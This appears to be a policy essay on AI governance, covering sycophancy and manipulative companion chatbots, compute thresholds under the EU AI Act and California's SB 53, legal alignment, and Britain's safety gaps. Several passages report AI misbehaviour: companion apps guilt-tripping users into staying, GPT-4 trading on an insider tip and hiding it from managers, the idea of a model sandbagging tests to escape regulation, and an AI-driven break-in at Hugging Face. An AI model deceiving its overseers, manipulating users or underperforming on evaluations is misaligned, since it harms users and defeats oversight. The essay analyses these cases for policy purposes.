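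It is hard to know when a model stops being too weak to be dangerous. One common approach, which Google's framework also uses, is to assess marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get. But small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the last would leave it 63 per cent higher than at the start, even if no single release looked reckless. Developers can at least test the worst case before release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained them as an attacker might, and reported that the retrained models did not reach its threshold for high capability.

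Open models also limit how much the safeguards on closed ones can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models perform as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the same holds for biology, and it may not, excellent filters on a closed model would keep a given ability from the public for perhaps half a year. That delay is still valuable because it gives others time to prepare defences, such as better screening of DNA orders.

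Such screening may be the last barrier in the pathogen case, and models could help people evade it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening programs. OpenAI has never released that version, but an open model of similar ability would give everyone something close to it.

### Human-like manner and flattery

For the teenager who confides in a chatbot every night, the important design choices are the ones that shape the conversation itself.

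Some of those choices are simple to reverse. Developers added the stutters and typing dots that Megan Garcia complained of in her lawsuit against Character.AI, and can quickly remove them. Flattery is harder to remove because it comes from training. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on ratings learns to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had started to give weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

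Experiments suggest that flattery changes what people do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that gives users what they prefer will therefore tend to make the problem worse.

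Engineers can reduce flattery by changing what they reward in training, or by adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs. Neither method is guaranteed to work, and nobody has an exact definition of flattery to test against. But outsiders can measure it roughly. Gray Swan publishes scores for sycophancy and for "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, alongside its figures on weapons and cheating.

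### Features that prolong use

The Center for Humane Technology argues that companies deliberately make chatbots seem human because emotionally dependent users chat for longer, which gives the companies more data for improving the product. This is an advocate's account of the companies' motives, but there is decent evidence on some of their methods. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, an effect explained by anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment.

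It is less certain that long use does lasting harm. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may just have chatted more. These experiments also recruited adults, so we can only guess, with some worry, what the results imply for a fifteen-year-old.

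### Minors and people in crisis

A company can give minors stricter default settings, such as no romantic role-play, reminders to take a break, and reports to parents. To do this without checking everyone's identity documents, it has to estimate users' ages, and it will make mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users, including 1 million minors, and its age estimator recognises 90 per cent of the minors but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors. The company would restrict 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and miss 100,000 minors. A third of the people on the stricter settings would be adults, who could reasonably complain. If the company let them switch the settings off without proof of age, minors would switch them off too.

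A chatbot system has to rely on a model to guess from a conversation that someone is in danger, and the model will sometimes be wrong. The response to that guess can still be reliable, because ordinary software can show a helpline number every time or bring in a trained person, without leaving the choice to the chatbot. The model should also judge the whole conversation, since lonely teenagers are likely to have long ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more dependable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken in long ones.

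Safeguards can also conflict. *From Alignment to Access Control* gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send email but must alert an emergency contact if a user threatens self-harm. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes precedence, and most current tools offer no good way to do so.

### Adult choice

The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Human* presents proposals from a working group that met in April 2026. The group proposes prohibiting "dangerous and deceptive anthropomorphic designs". It also wants AI products to prompt people to think instead of thinking for them, and it wants no AI to monitor or steer anyone's emotional state. The group believes relationships and learning require some effort and discomfort, which a tireless and agreeable machine takes away.

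These aims sometimes conflict. A chatbot can't detect that a user is suicidal without monitoring the user's emotional state, and suggesting a helpline is a way of steering that state. Read literally, the third proposal would prohibit one of the best protections for the teenager. The Center surely doesn't intend that, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies, including terms for what the company may do with what it learns.

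The main objection is that many adults like human-like chatbots and benefit from them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, also led by De Freitas, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. A widower who sleeps better after talking to a chatbot, and knows it is software, could reasonably say that this is nobody else's business. Warmth also makes a chatbot more useful for practising a language or rehearsing a difficult conversation. Someone who asks for a finished letter usually wants the letter rather than a prompt to think harder about it.

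The case for a ban depends largely on what counts as "deceptive". A chatbot that claims to be human or a licensed therapist gives adults false information when they are deciding whether to use it, so banning such claims takes nothing from the widower. Guilt-tripping people who try to leave is also hard to defend as something they chose, since the experiments found that it worked by provoking anger and curiosity. For adults, the case for banning warmth by itself is weak.

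Flattery is a harder case because adults do choose it. Cheng's participants trusted the flattering model more, even though it made them worse at settling their quarrels. A company could let users pick a blunter or gentler tone and still train the model not to tell them they are right when they are wrong, though some users would presumably leave for a rival whose model flattered them.

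## Turning a legal rule into a design requirement

If a legislature banned deceptive chatbots, engineers would still have to work out which sentences count as deceptive. Most legal duties on AI leave questions like this open, because legislators use general words to cover products that don't exist yet. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Engineers can't build to that requirement until someone chooses a measurement, a test and a passing score.

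These choices can determine what the law means in practice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A program that shortlists all the qualified applicants and no one else satisfies "equal opportunity", which compares only qualified applicants. It fails "statistical parity", which compares whole groups, because it shortlists 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. To reach parity, an engineer would have to add 20 unqualified women or drop 20 qualified men. A law that only requires the program to be fair does not specify which version to build.

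### Five steps from a law to a certificate

*A five-layer framework for AI governance*, by Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene, divides this work into five steps. A law sets the goal, and a standard turns it into specific requirements. An assessment procedure describes how to test each requirement, and tools and metrics make the test possible. Certification then confirms that the system passed. For the hiring program, the standard might specify whether to use equal opportunity or parity, and the procedure might specify which applications to test. Free software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 could then calculate the result.

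Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to two subjects. For fairness, they found laws, standards and plenty of free software, but few certifiers. India has no AI-specific law, but it has a detailed fairness standard, and its government is funding a tool to go with it. The standard covers only systems that learn from labelled tables of data, so it would be little use for testing a chatbot.

They found gaps at every step of incident reporting. Two leading public databases define an AI incident differently, whereas security researchers share a common catalogue of software flaws. California has since defined the term in SB 53, but that definition did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

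The framework is a useful checklist for finding gaps, but neither case tests whether filling them makes AI safer. Agarwal also works for the Indian government department behind the fairness standard and helped devise one of its metrics. In practice, the steps often happen in a different order. For example, legislators wrote companies' existing safety frameworks into law.

### From systemic risk to a filter setting

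Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from those models' capabilities. It also requires them to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This wording assumes that someone has already completed the middle steps of the framework.

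| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A binding duty, backed by fines | A statement of how much risk is acceptable |
| Standard | The voluntary Code of Practice | A European standard for general-purpose models |
| Assessment procedure | General requirements in the Code and each developer's own methods | A detailed protocol that makes companies' results comparable |
| Tools and metrics | Tests of biology knowledge, hacking and refusals | An agreed way to convert scores into a probability of harm |
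| Certification | Outside evaluators and supervision by the AI Office | A body that certifies models as meeting the duty |

The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of biological weapons and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. A company might decide that its model must not give a novice significant help in making one. Its staff then need a test, such as the virology test on which an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above human experts. That score is evidence of extensive knowledge, but it doesn't measure how many more attacks the model's release would cause. Someone at the company still has to judge whether the score justifies a filter for questions about pathogens.

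If the company adds a filter, engineers must decide how suspicious a question has to look before the filter blocks it. Neither the Act nor the Code gives the right threshold, so engineers choose the number that puts a broad duty to protect the European public into practice.

A numerical limit in the Act itself would be easier to enforce, but one written in 2024 would probably have become outdated, because models soon reach top scores on many tests. The more practical remedy is to add common tests and minimum scores to the Code and update them every few months.

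### Why the European standards were late

For high-risk systems such as hiring software, the EU planned to supply the details through harmonised standards, as it does for machinery and toys. European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. It can use another method, but then it has to show that it is good enough.

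The Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties for hiring software were due to apply in August 2026, so companies would have had to prepare without the standards.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing a lack of harmonised standards, guidance and other compliance tools, and saying that member states had been slow to name the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the rules. Under its proposal, the duties would start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than a final deadline. Legislators preferred fixed dates, and under the Digital Omnibus the duties start 16 months later than planned for hiring software and 12 months later for AI in products such as medical devices.

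Fixed dates let companies plan, and they stop a slow committee from postponing the law indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission could have used this power instead of asking for a delay, but its officials would have faced many of the same technical problems.

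Some of the difficulty comes from the subject. A standard for pressure cookers can specify the pressure at which a valve must open, but one for hiring software must address risks to people's rights, and the committee members writing it may disagree about what fairness means. Better engineering will not resolve that disagreement. Even once the standards exist, most companies selling hiring software will be able to certify their own compliance, so the last of the five steps will often lack an outside check.

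The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to reduce systemic risk, because the Code of Practice was already available in place of a formal standard. Experts drafted the Code in about ten months, finishing roughly two months after their own deadline. A voluntary code is easier to finish than a formal standard, but following it does not give a company the same legal presumption of compliance.

### How laws count training compute

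Legislators must also decide which models a duty covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using the number of operations used to train a model as an initial filter. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, outsiders can check it against the chips a company used, and models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. The paper recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

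The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Act's preamble counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that other models produce). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data.

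The same model can therefore have different compute totals under European and Californian law. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The European total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the Californian total excludes synthetic data, it is 9 × 10²⁵, just below the state's threshold.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. An Anthropic employee later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Most of the 2026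 models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold even when reinforcement learning counts, though many probably still exceed Europe's.

This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because a single model above the threshold brings a company under the law. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If either did, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers.

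SB 53's duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply only to models trained with more computing power than a set threshold. Anthropic could legally release a very capable model below the threshold without a transparency report, while a rival would have to publish one for a weaker model above it. Anthropic does publish reports on its models, but SB 53 does not require them for models below the threshold. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

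The mismatch will probably grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability level falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below even the European threshold.

Meanwhile, more companies can afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that Kaplan describes.

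This problem is already part of the debate in Washington. In October 2026, David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later said that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's figures show that this estimate is wrong for most of Anthropic's recent models. Sacks is right, though, that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more and more small companies unless the law exempted them in some other way.

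### Other ways to decide who is covered

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Easy to check, and spares small firms | Misses a start-up that trains a dangerous model with investors' money |
| Compute relative to the largest model | Keeps the number of covered models steady | A model can drop out without becoming any safer |
| Pretraining loss | Reflects better algorithms as well as more computing | Misses gains from later training |
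| Tested capability | Closest to the danger itself | Someone must test a model before knowing whether the law applies |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss to help set shared limits on development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they could better understand and monitor their models.

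Loss misses a lot of what makes a model capable. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the disclosure of loss figures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on them. One is that developers might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can create its own safety problems.

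Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, and harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

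Direct tests of capability avoid these problems but create others. A test stops distinguishing between models once they reach top scores. Ho and colleagues partly solve this by combining many tests into a single scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. A general scale could still miss a small model that is good only at biology. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test if a high score would bring it under the law. Anthropic proposes combining tests of final capabilities with measures of how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes.

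The most sensible rule would probably use several triggers, each for a different duty. A low compute threshold could determine which developers must test their models, and the test results could determine which safeguards they must adopt. Revenue could determine how much paperwork a company has to file, but low revenue should not exempt a dangerous model from safeguards. California can move in this direction because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

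### Building AI that follows the law

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems themselves should follow legal rules and reason with legal methods, in addition to whatever the law requires of the companies that build them. Companies now largely write the principles their models follow. Kolt and colleagues argue that laws made through democratic institutions are a more legitimate guide for systems that millions of people use.

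They describe three ways to do this. One is to base the requirement on the content of the law. An agent marketing a product would avoid fraudulent claims, and an agent building a website would respect copyright, as a human in the same job must. This would not require treating the AI as a legal person. SB 53 makes a similar comparison when it refers to conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human committed it.

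Another approach is to borrow the methods judges use when a rule is unclear. A system might compare a new situation with earlier cases, apply established principles for reading a text, or identify what the rule was meant to achieve. These methods could also help a model interpret its developer's principles, which are often as vague as a statute.

Finally, engineers could model AI systems on legal relationships. Under agency law, an employee has limited authority, must sometimes ask for clarification and can delegate only certain tasks. A coding agent built this way would check with its user before deleting a database. Researchers have also proposed a duty of loyalty to the user, like the one a lawyer owes a client. This duty could protect the teenager in distress more than general law does, which usually allows a friend to flatter someone or make them feel guilty for leaving.

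The evidence so far is limited. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues tested two legal techniques on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations: rewriting ambiguous rules and giving models instructions for interpreting them. Both made judgements about the rules more consistent. This is encouraging, but models can also agree on a wrong interpretation.

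A model may also understand a rule and still break it. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio and received an illegal insider tip. It had been told that its managers disapproved of insider trading, but it usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from them. Newer models may behave better. Kolt and colleagues want researchers to develop tests of legal compliance in realistic settings. Someone will have to decide what counts as passing, so legal alignment still needs standards and assessment procedures.

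Laws can also conflict. Some American states let one person record a phone call, while others require everyone's consent. An agent could comply with both by following the stricter rule. But if a court in one country ordered it to hand over emails that another country's privacy law required it to keep secret, it could not obey both. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the developer, the user, the servers or the people affected are located. They suggest starting from the rules courts already use to choose between countries' laws, but it is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice for an AI system.

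Vague laws are a problem even within one country. Many crimes depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear how to apply that idea to a model. An agent may also have to interpret a term like "reasonable care" in a second, thousands of times a day, with nobody reviewing the result, whereas a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. It would be safer to make the agent ask a person before it takes a serious or irreversible action.

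The hardest objection is that some laws are unjust. An AI that obeyed every law could help a government find people who had broken the law by criticising it. Kolt and colleagues base their case on laws made through legitimate institutions, and they describe legal compliance as a minimum that other ethical principles should supplement. Under those principles, a model could refuse to help with the search even if it was legal. But if a developer can decide which laws are too unjust to follow, it regains some of the power that legal alignment was meant to give the public.

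## The argument that each layer needs the others

Engineers can build to a legal rule only after someone has turned it into tests, and the tests mean little if nobody outside the company can check the results. Many people conclude that countries should develop law, governance mechanisms and safer designs together. Tshilidzi Marwala's United Nations University article *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* argues that law and governance cannot replace each other, because law usually assigns responsibility after harm, while governance works earlier but often has no force without law behind it. The article's third layer is "balance", the weighing of trade-offs such as speed against safety, rather than design. It also calls the separation of these subjects a main reason many AI policies fail, but does not compare policies that combined them with policies that did not.

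With design as the third layer, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials cannot tell a company that obeys a law from one that only seems to, unless someone can measure what the law requires.
2. Auditors and testers without legal authority depend on the consent of the companies they check.
3. Companies cut safety features that cost too much, unless someone outside the company puts pressure on them.
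4. Countries must therefore build the three layers together.

### Britain's ten gaps

Britain is a useful test of this argument because it has skilled testers but no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, and these gaps can be sorted by layer.

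| Layer | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Legal layer | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk; powers to restrict or halt a model; liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |
| Governance mechanisms | Powers of access to models; independent checks on safety claims; evidence of safety before release; compulsory incident reports |
| Design layer | Controls on training, containment and internal use; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

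Filling one of these gaps often does little good unless someone fills another. Parliament could let ministers halt a dangerous model, but without incident reports they might not know which model to halt. If the developer had already published the model's weights, an order to halt it would come too late.

The committee recommends a fix for each gap. It also describes five "interlocking" approaches that may all be necessary, and it thinks each has limits if pursued alone. The five are targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. All are mainly legal, so they show more about how laws depend on one another than about how law depends on engineering. The ten gaps are better evidence that each layer needs the others, although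 a list of missing rules cannot show how many accidents those rules would have prevented.

### What officials can check

Other countries have written many rules that would be hard to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty places that have no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union. It finds 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in laws, guidance, strategies and bills, of which 136 concern evaluating models or checking claims about them.

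Most of the evaluation provisions name a kind of test without saying what counts as failure. A company told to do "safety testing" could choose an easy test, pass it and truthfully report that it had complied. Only two provisions mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Officials would most want this test when the concern is someone seeking a model's help with a pathogen. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment. Fewer than a quarter of the rules on assessing large-scale risks require the assessor to share the results with a named authority.

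Bans are not much better. Schwab and colleagues found 39 absolute prohibitions, of which 27 name no way of detecting a breach.

But many laws work without any measurement of a model. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online can show that someone has wronged her without a benchmark, and the police can investigate her complaint. This may be why legislators mostly ban uses of AI rather than capabilities. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 address what people do with AI and 24 address what a system can do. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

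The first premise is therefore too broad. It holds for hidden dangers, such as a model's knowledge of virology or its tendency to sabotage a test, which may leave no victim to complain until it is too late. The danger to the teenager who confides in a chatbot is only partly hidden. A parent may find the conversation on a phone, but nobody outside the company can tell from one conversation how often its crisis detection fails.

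Even where the premise is true, the measurement may not exist. In late November the AI Security Institute warned Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A company with no way to prove that its system is safe could not honestly comply with a statute requiring that proof.

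### Testers who need permission

The AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. At a summit in November 2023, developers agreed to testing before release, but within months the institute could not get access to some of their models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had. The government replied that it does not give a running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public therefore cannot easily tell which companies cooperate.

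Access would not be enough if the institute could not act on its findings. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's work before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The institute is not a regulator and could not have held back a release even if it had predicted the images, so her example does not show that it missed anything.

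This is common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, and only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Across all subjects, 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and four of those require an evaluation. In the study's detailed count, two of the four apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although its abstract includes only the EU one.

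The study is a working paper that counts sections of text, so a law with many short sections scores higher than one with a single strict duty. Its categories also come partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. But neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as six binding provisions out of 136.

A better objection is that companies sometimes obey rules that do not legally bind them. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI, and chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves, although the industry resisted at first.

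In the Emirates the guidance works because a regulator already has power over the banks, and in Japan the government can refuse to buy from a company that ignores the guidance. Chile fits this explanation less well, but adding a label to a chatbot costs very little. These cases suggest that testers need some power over a company, and that a new AI statute is only one way to get it. Britain's institute has few other sources of power because it doesn't license developers or buy their products on a large scale.

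The threat of legal penalties can also discourage companies from sharing information. India's AI guidelines propose an incident database that carries no threat of penalty, in the hope that companies will report more openly. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but a company with something serious to hide could say nothing. To address this, a law could require reports and promise not to punish companies for what they promptly disclose.

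Another difficulty for Britain is that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond its jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes. Researchers told MPs in July that the country cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). If Parliament demanded early access to every model, a developer might keep its newest one out of Britain, and the institute could lose access that it now gets by asking. Britain could still make testing a condition of selling there, but it would have less leverage than a government has over a company based in its own country.

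### Which safeguards companies build

A company that pays for safety when its rivals don't can lose business to them, which is the usual reason for expecting companies to cut corners. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) provides some more direct evidence. It rates twenty technical mechanisms for governing a model while people are using it. Monitoring mechanisms record what the model does, verification mechanisms help show that the records are true, and enforcement mechanisms limit what the model or its users can do.

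Ansari also assessed each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three skill levels and four roles, such as the user or the company running the model. The last column counts only the combinations for which the mechanism is relevant.

| Type | Example | In commercial use | Rated adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Linking each request to a customer's account | 4 of 6 | 10 of 40 combinations |
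| Verification | Proof of which model produced an answer | 4 of 7 | 13 of 57 |
| Enforcement | Filters, permissions and off-switches | 7 of 7 | 15 of 57 |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms therefore rely on technology that at least one major company already sells. Companies have their own reasons to build most of these, since they need to bill customers, keep out intruders and enforce their rules.

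Three of the five missing mechanisms would give outsiders evidence they could check themselves. One would run a model inside sealed hardware that certifies which model produced an answer, so a regulator could confirm that customers were using the version that passed testing. Ansari thinks companies could offer this in two or three years, and that their product decisions are holding it back rather than missing technology. This supports the third premise, because companies have built the controls they need and left out one that would mainly help other people check them.

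The ratings also show that a mechanism's effectiveness depends heavily on who has authority over it. An off-switch helps a company that wants to stop a model, but it does not protect the public from a company that refuses to use it. The possible authorities Ansari considers are national regulators, groups of states, industry, and marketplaces such as cloud providers. Groups of states could set up shared certification that no single country could create. But legal authority would not fix technical weaknesses. Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and retraining a model can remove the safeguards inside it. One person assigned the ratings, although a second checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

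Companies sometimes pay for safeguards that no law requires, as OpenAI did when it paused training and extended its monitoring after the July attack. But the company had just broken into another company's systems and faced heavy public criticism, so this is not a clear case of acting without outside pressure. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that people at leading AI companies had said "intervention is needed". Their worry may be sincere, but large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford.

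The third premise is most convincing when a safeguard protects people who are not customers. A bank will pay for an AI agent that does not delete the bank's records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

### The case for a halt

Some people would rely mainly on a single legal measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, longtime AI risk researchers, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. They believe nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. If they are right, an audit of such a system or a promise from its developer would be worth very little.

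Supporters of a halt reject the premise that law depends on measuring models. Under a halt, officials would mainly have to find computer chips. They would not have to decide whether a model had hidden aims, because nobody would be allowed to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit on chips, making it illegal to have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

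Recent warnings make this view harder to dismiss. In the letter that Burnham read out, the AI Security Institute said, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. If safety research cannot keep up with AI development, slowing that development is an obvious response.

A halt would still need a governance mechanism, because inspectors would have to enter data centres in rival countries and compare what they found with chip sales. This is probably easier than looking for hidden aims in a model, but still difficult. Limits on training alone would also leave a gap. Ansari notes that a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one model may take only 10²⁴ in another that does much more computing each time it answers. Limits on chips would cover computing for both training and answering, but they would also affect many people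 who use chips for other purposes.

Negotiators would have few national laws to build on. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, one addresses help with weapons of mass destruction, none addresses hacking abilities, and none takes effect at a set level of capability. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for narrower bans, asked in September 2025 for an international agreement by the end of 2026. The campaign wants independent evaluation before release and an international body to audit compliance. Burnham is now seeking an agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027.

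A halt would also do nothing for the teenager, because the chatbots already on sale are good enough to keep a lonely person talking.

### The case for resilience

By contrast, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could mean hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack, DNA suppliers that screen their orders, and schools with enough counsellors to notice a pupil in trouble.

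People who put resilience first can accept that companies will sometimes cut safeguards, but they reject the third premise's assumption that safety depends mainly on how developers design their models. They have a strong point, because a hospital's backups work whether the attacker used a closed American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI at all. The other layers are weakest against open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, and foreign developers, which a national regulator may be unable to reach.

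But if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to build defences. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A hospital that takes five years to replace its software cannot keep up with attacks that increase that quickly. Few organisations will spend money on resilience unasked, so it may take laws and inspections to make them do it. Resilience is a valuable addition to the three layers, and in some countries the next pound may be better spent on it than on another audit, but it would be a poor substitute for stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic.

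### The case for markets

People who trust companies and markets reject the third premise more directly. They think customers already provide the outside pressure, and companies can respond to it faster than any legislature can. Business buyers can leave a supplier whose agents cheat, and a scandal can cost a company more than a fine would. Some practitioners cited by Schwab and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to become shared standards and market expectations that work much like regulation.

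Companies have the advantage of speed. Within weeks of hearing from outside testers, OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had stopped refusing dangerous requests. Europe's standards for high-risk AI, by contrast, were so late that legislators had to postpone the law. Fear of bad regulation also has some basis. In a House of Lords debate in June, one speaker said that British ministers worry about harming growth and point to Europe, where rules had damaged innovation, but insisted that regulation and growth are compatible (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

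The committee that listed Britain's ten gaps also argues that regulation would help growth, because people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It cites estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but nobody knows how much of that gain depends on stricter rules.

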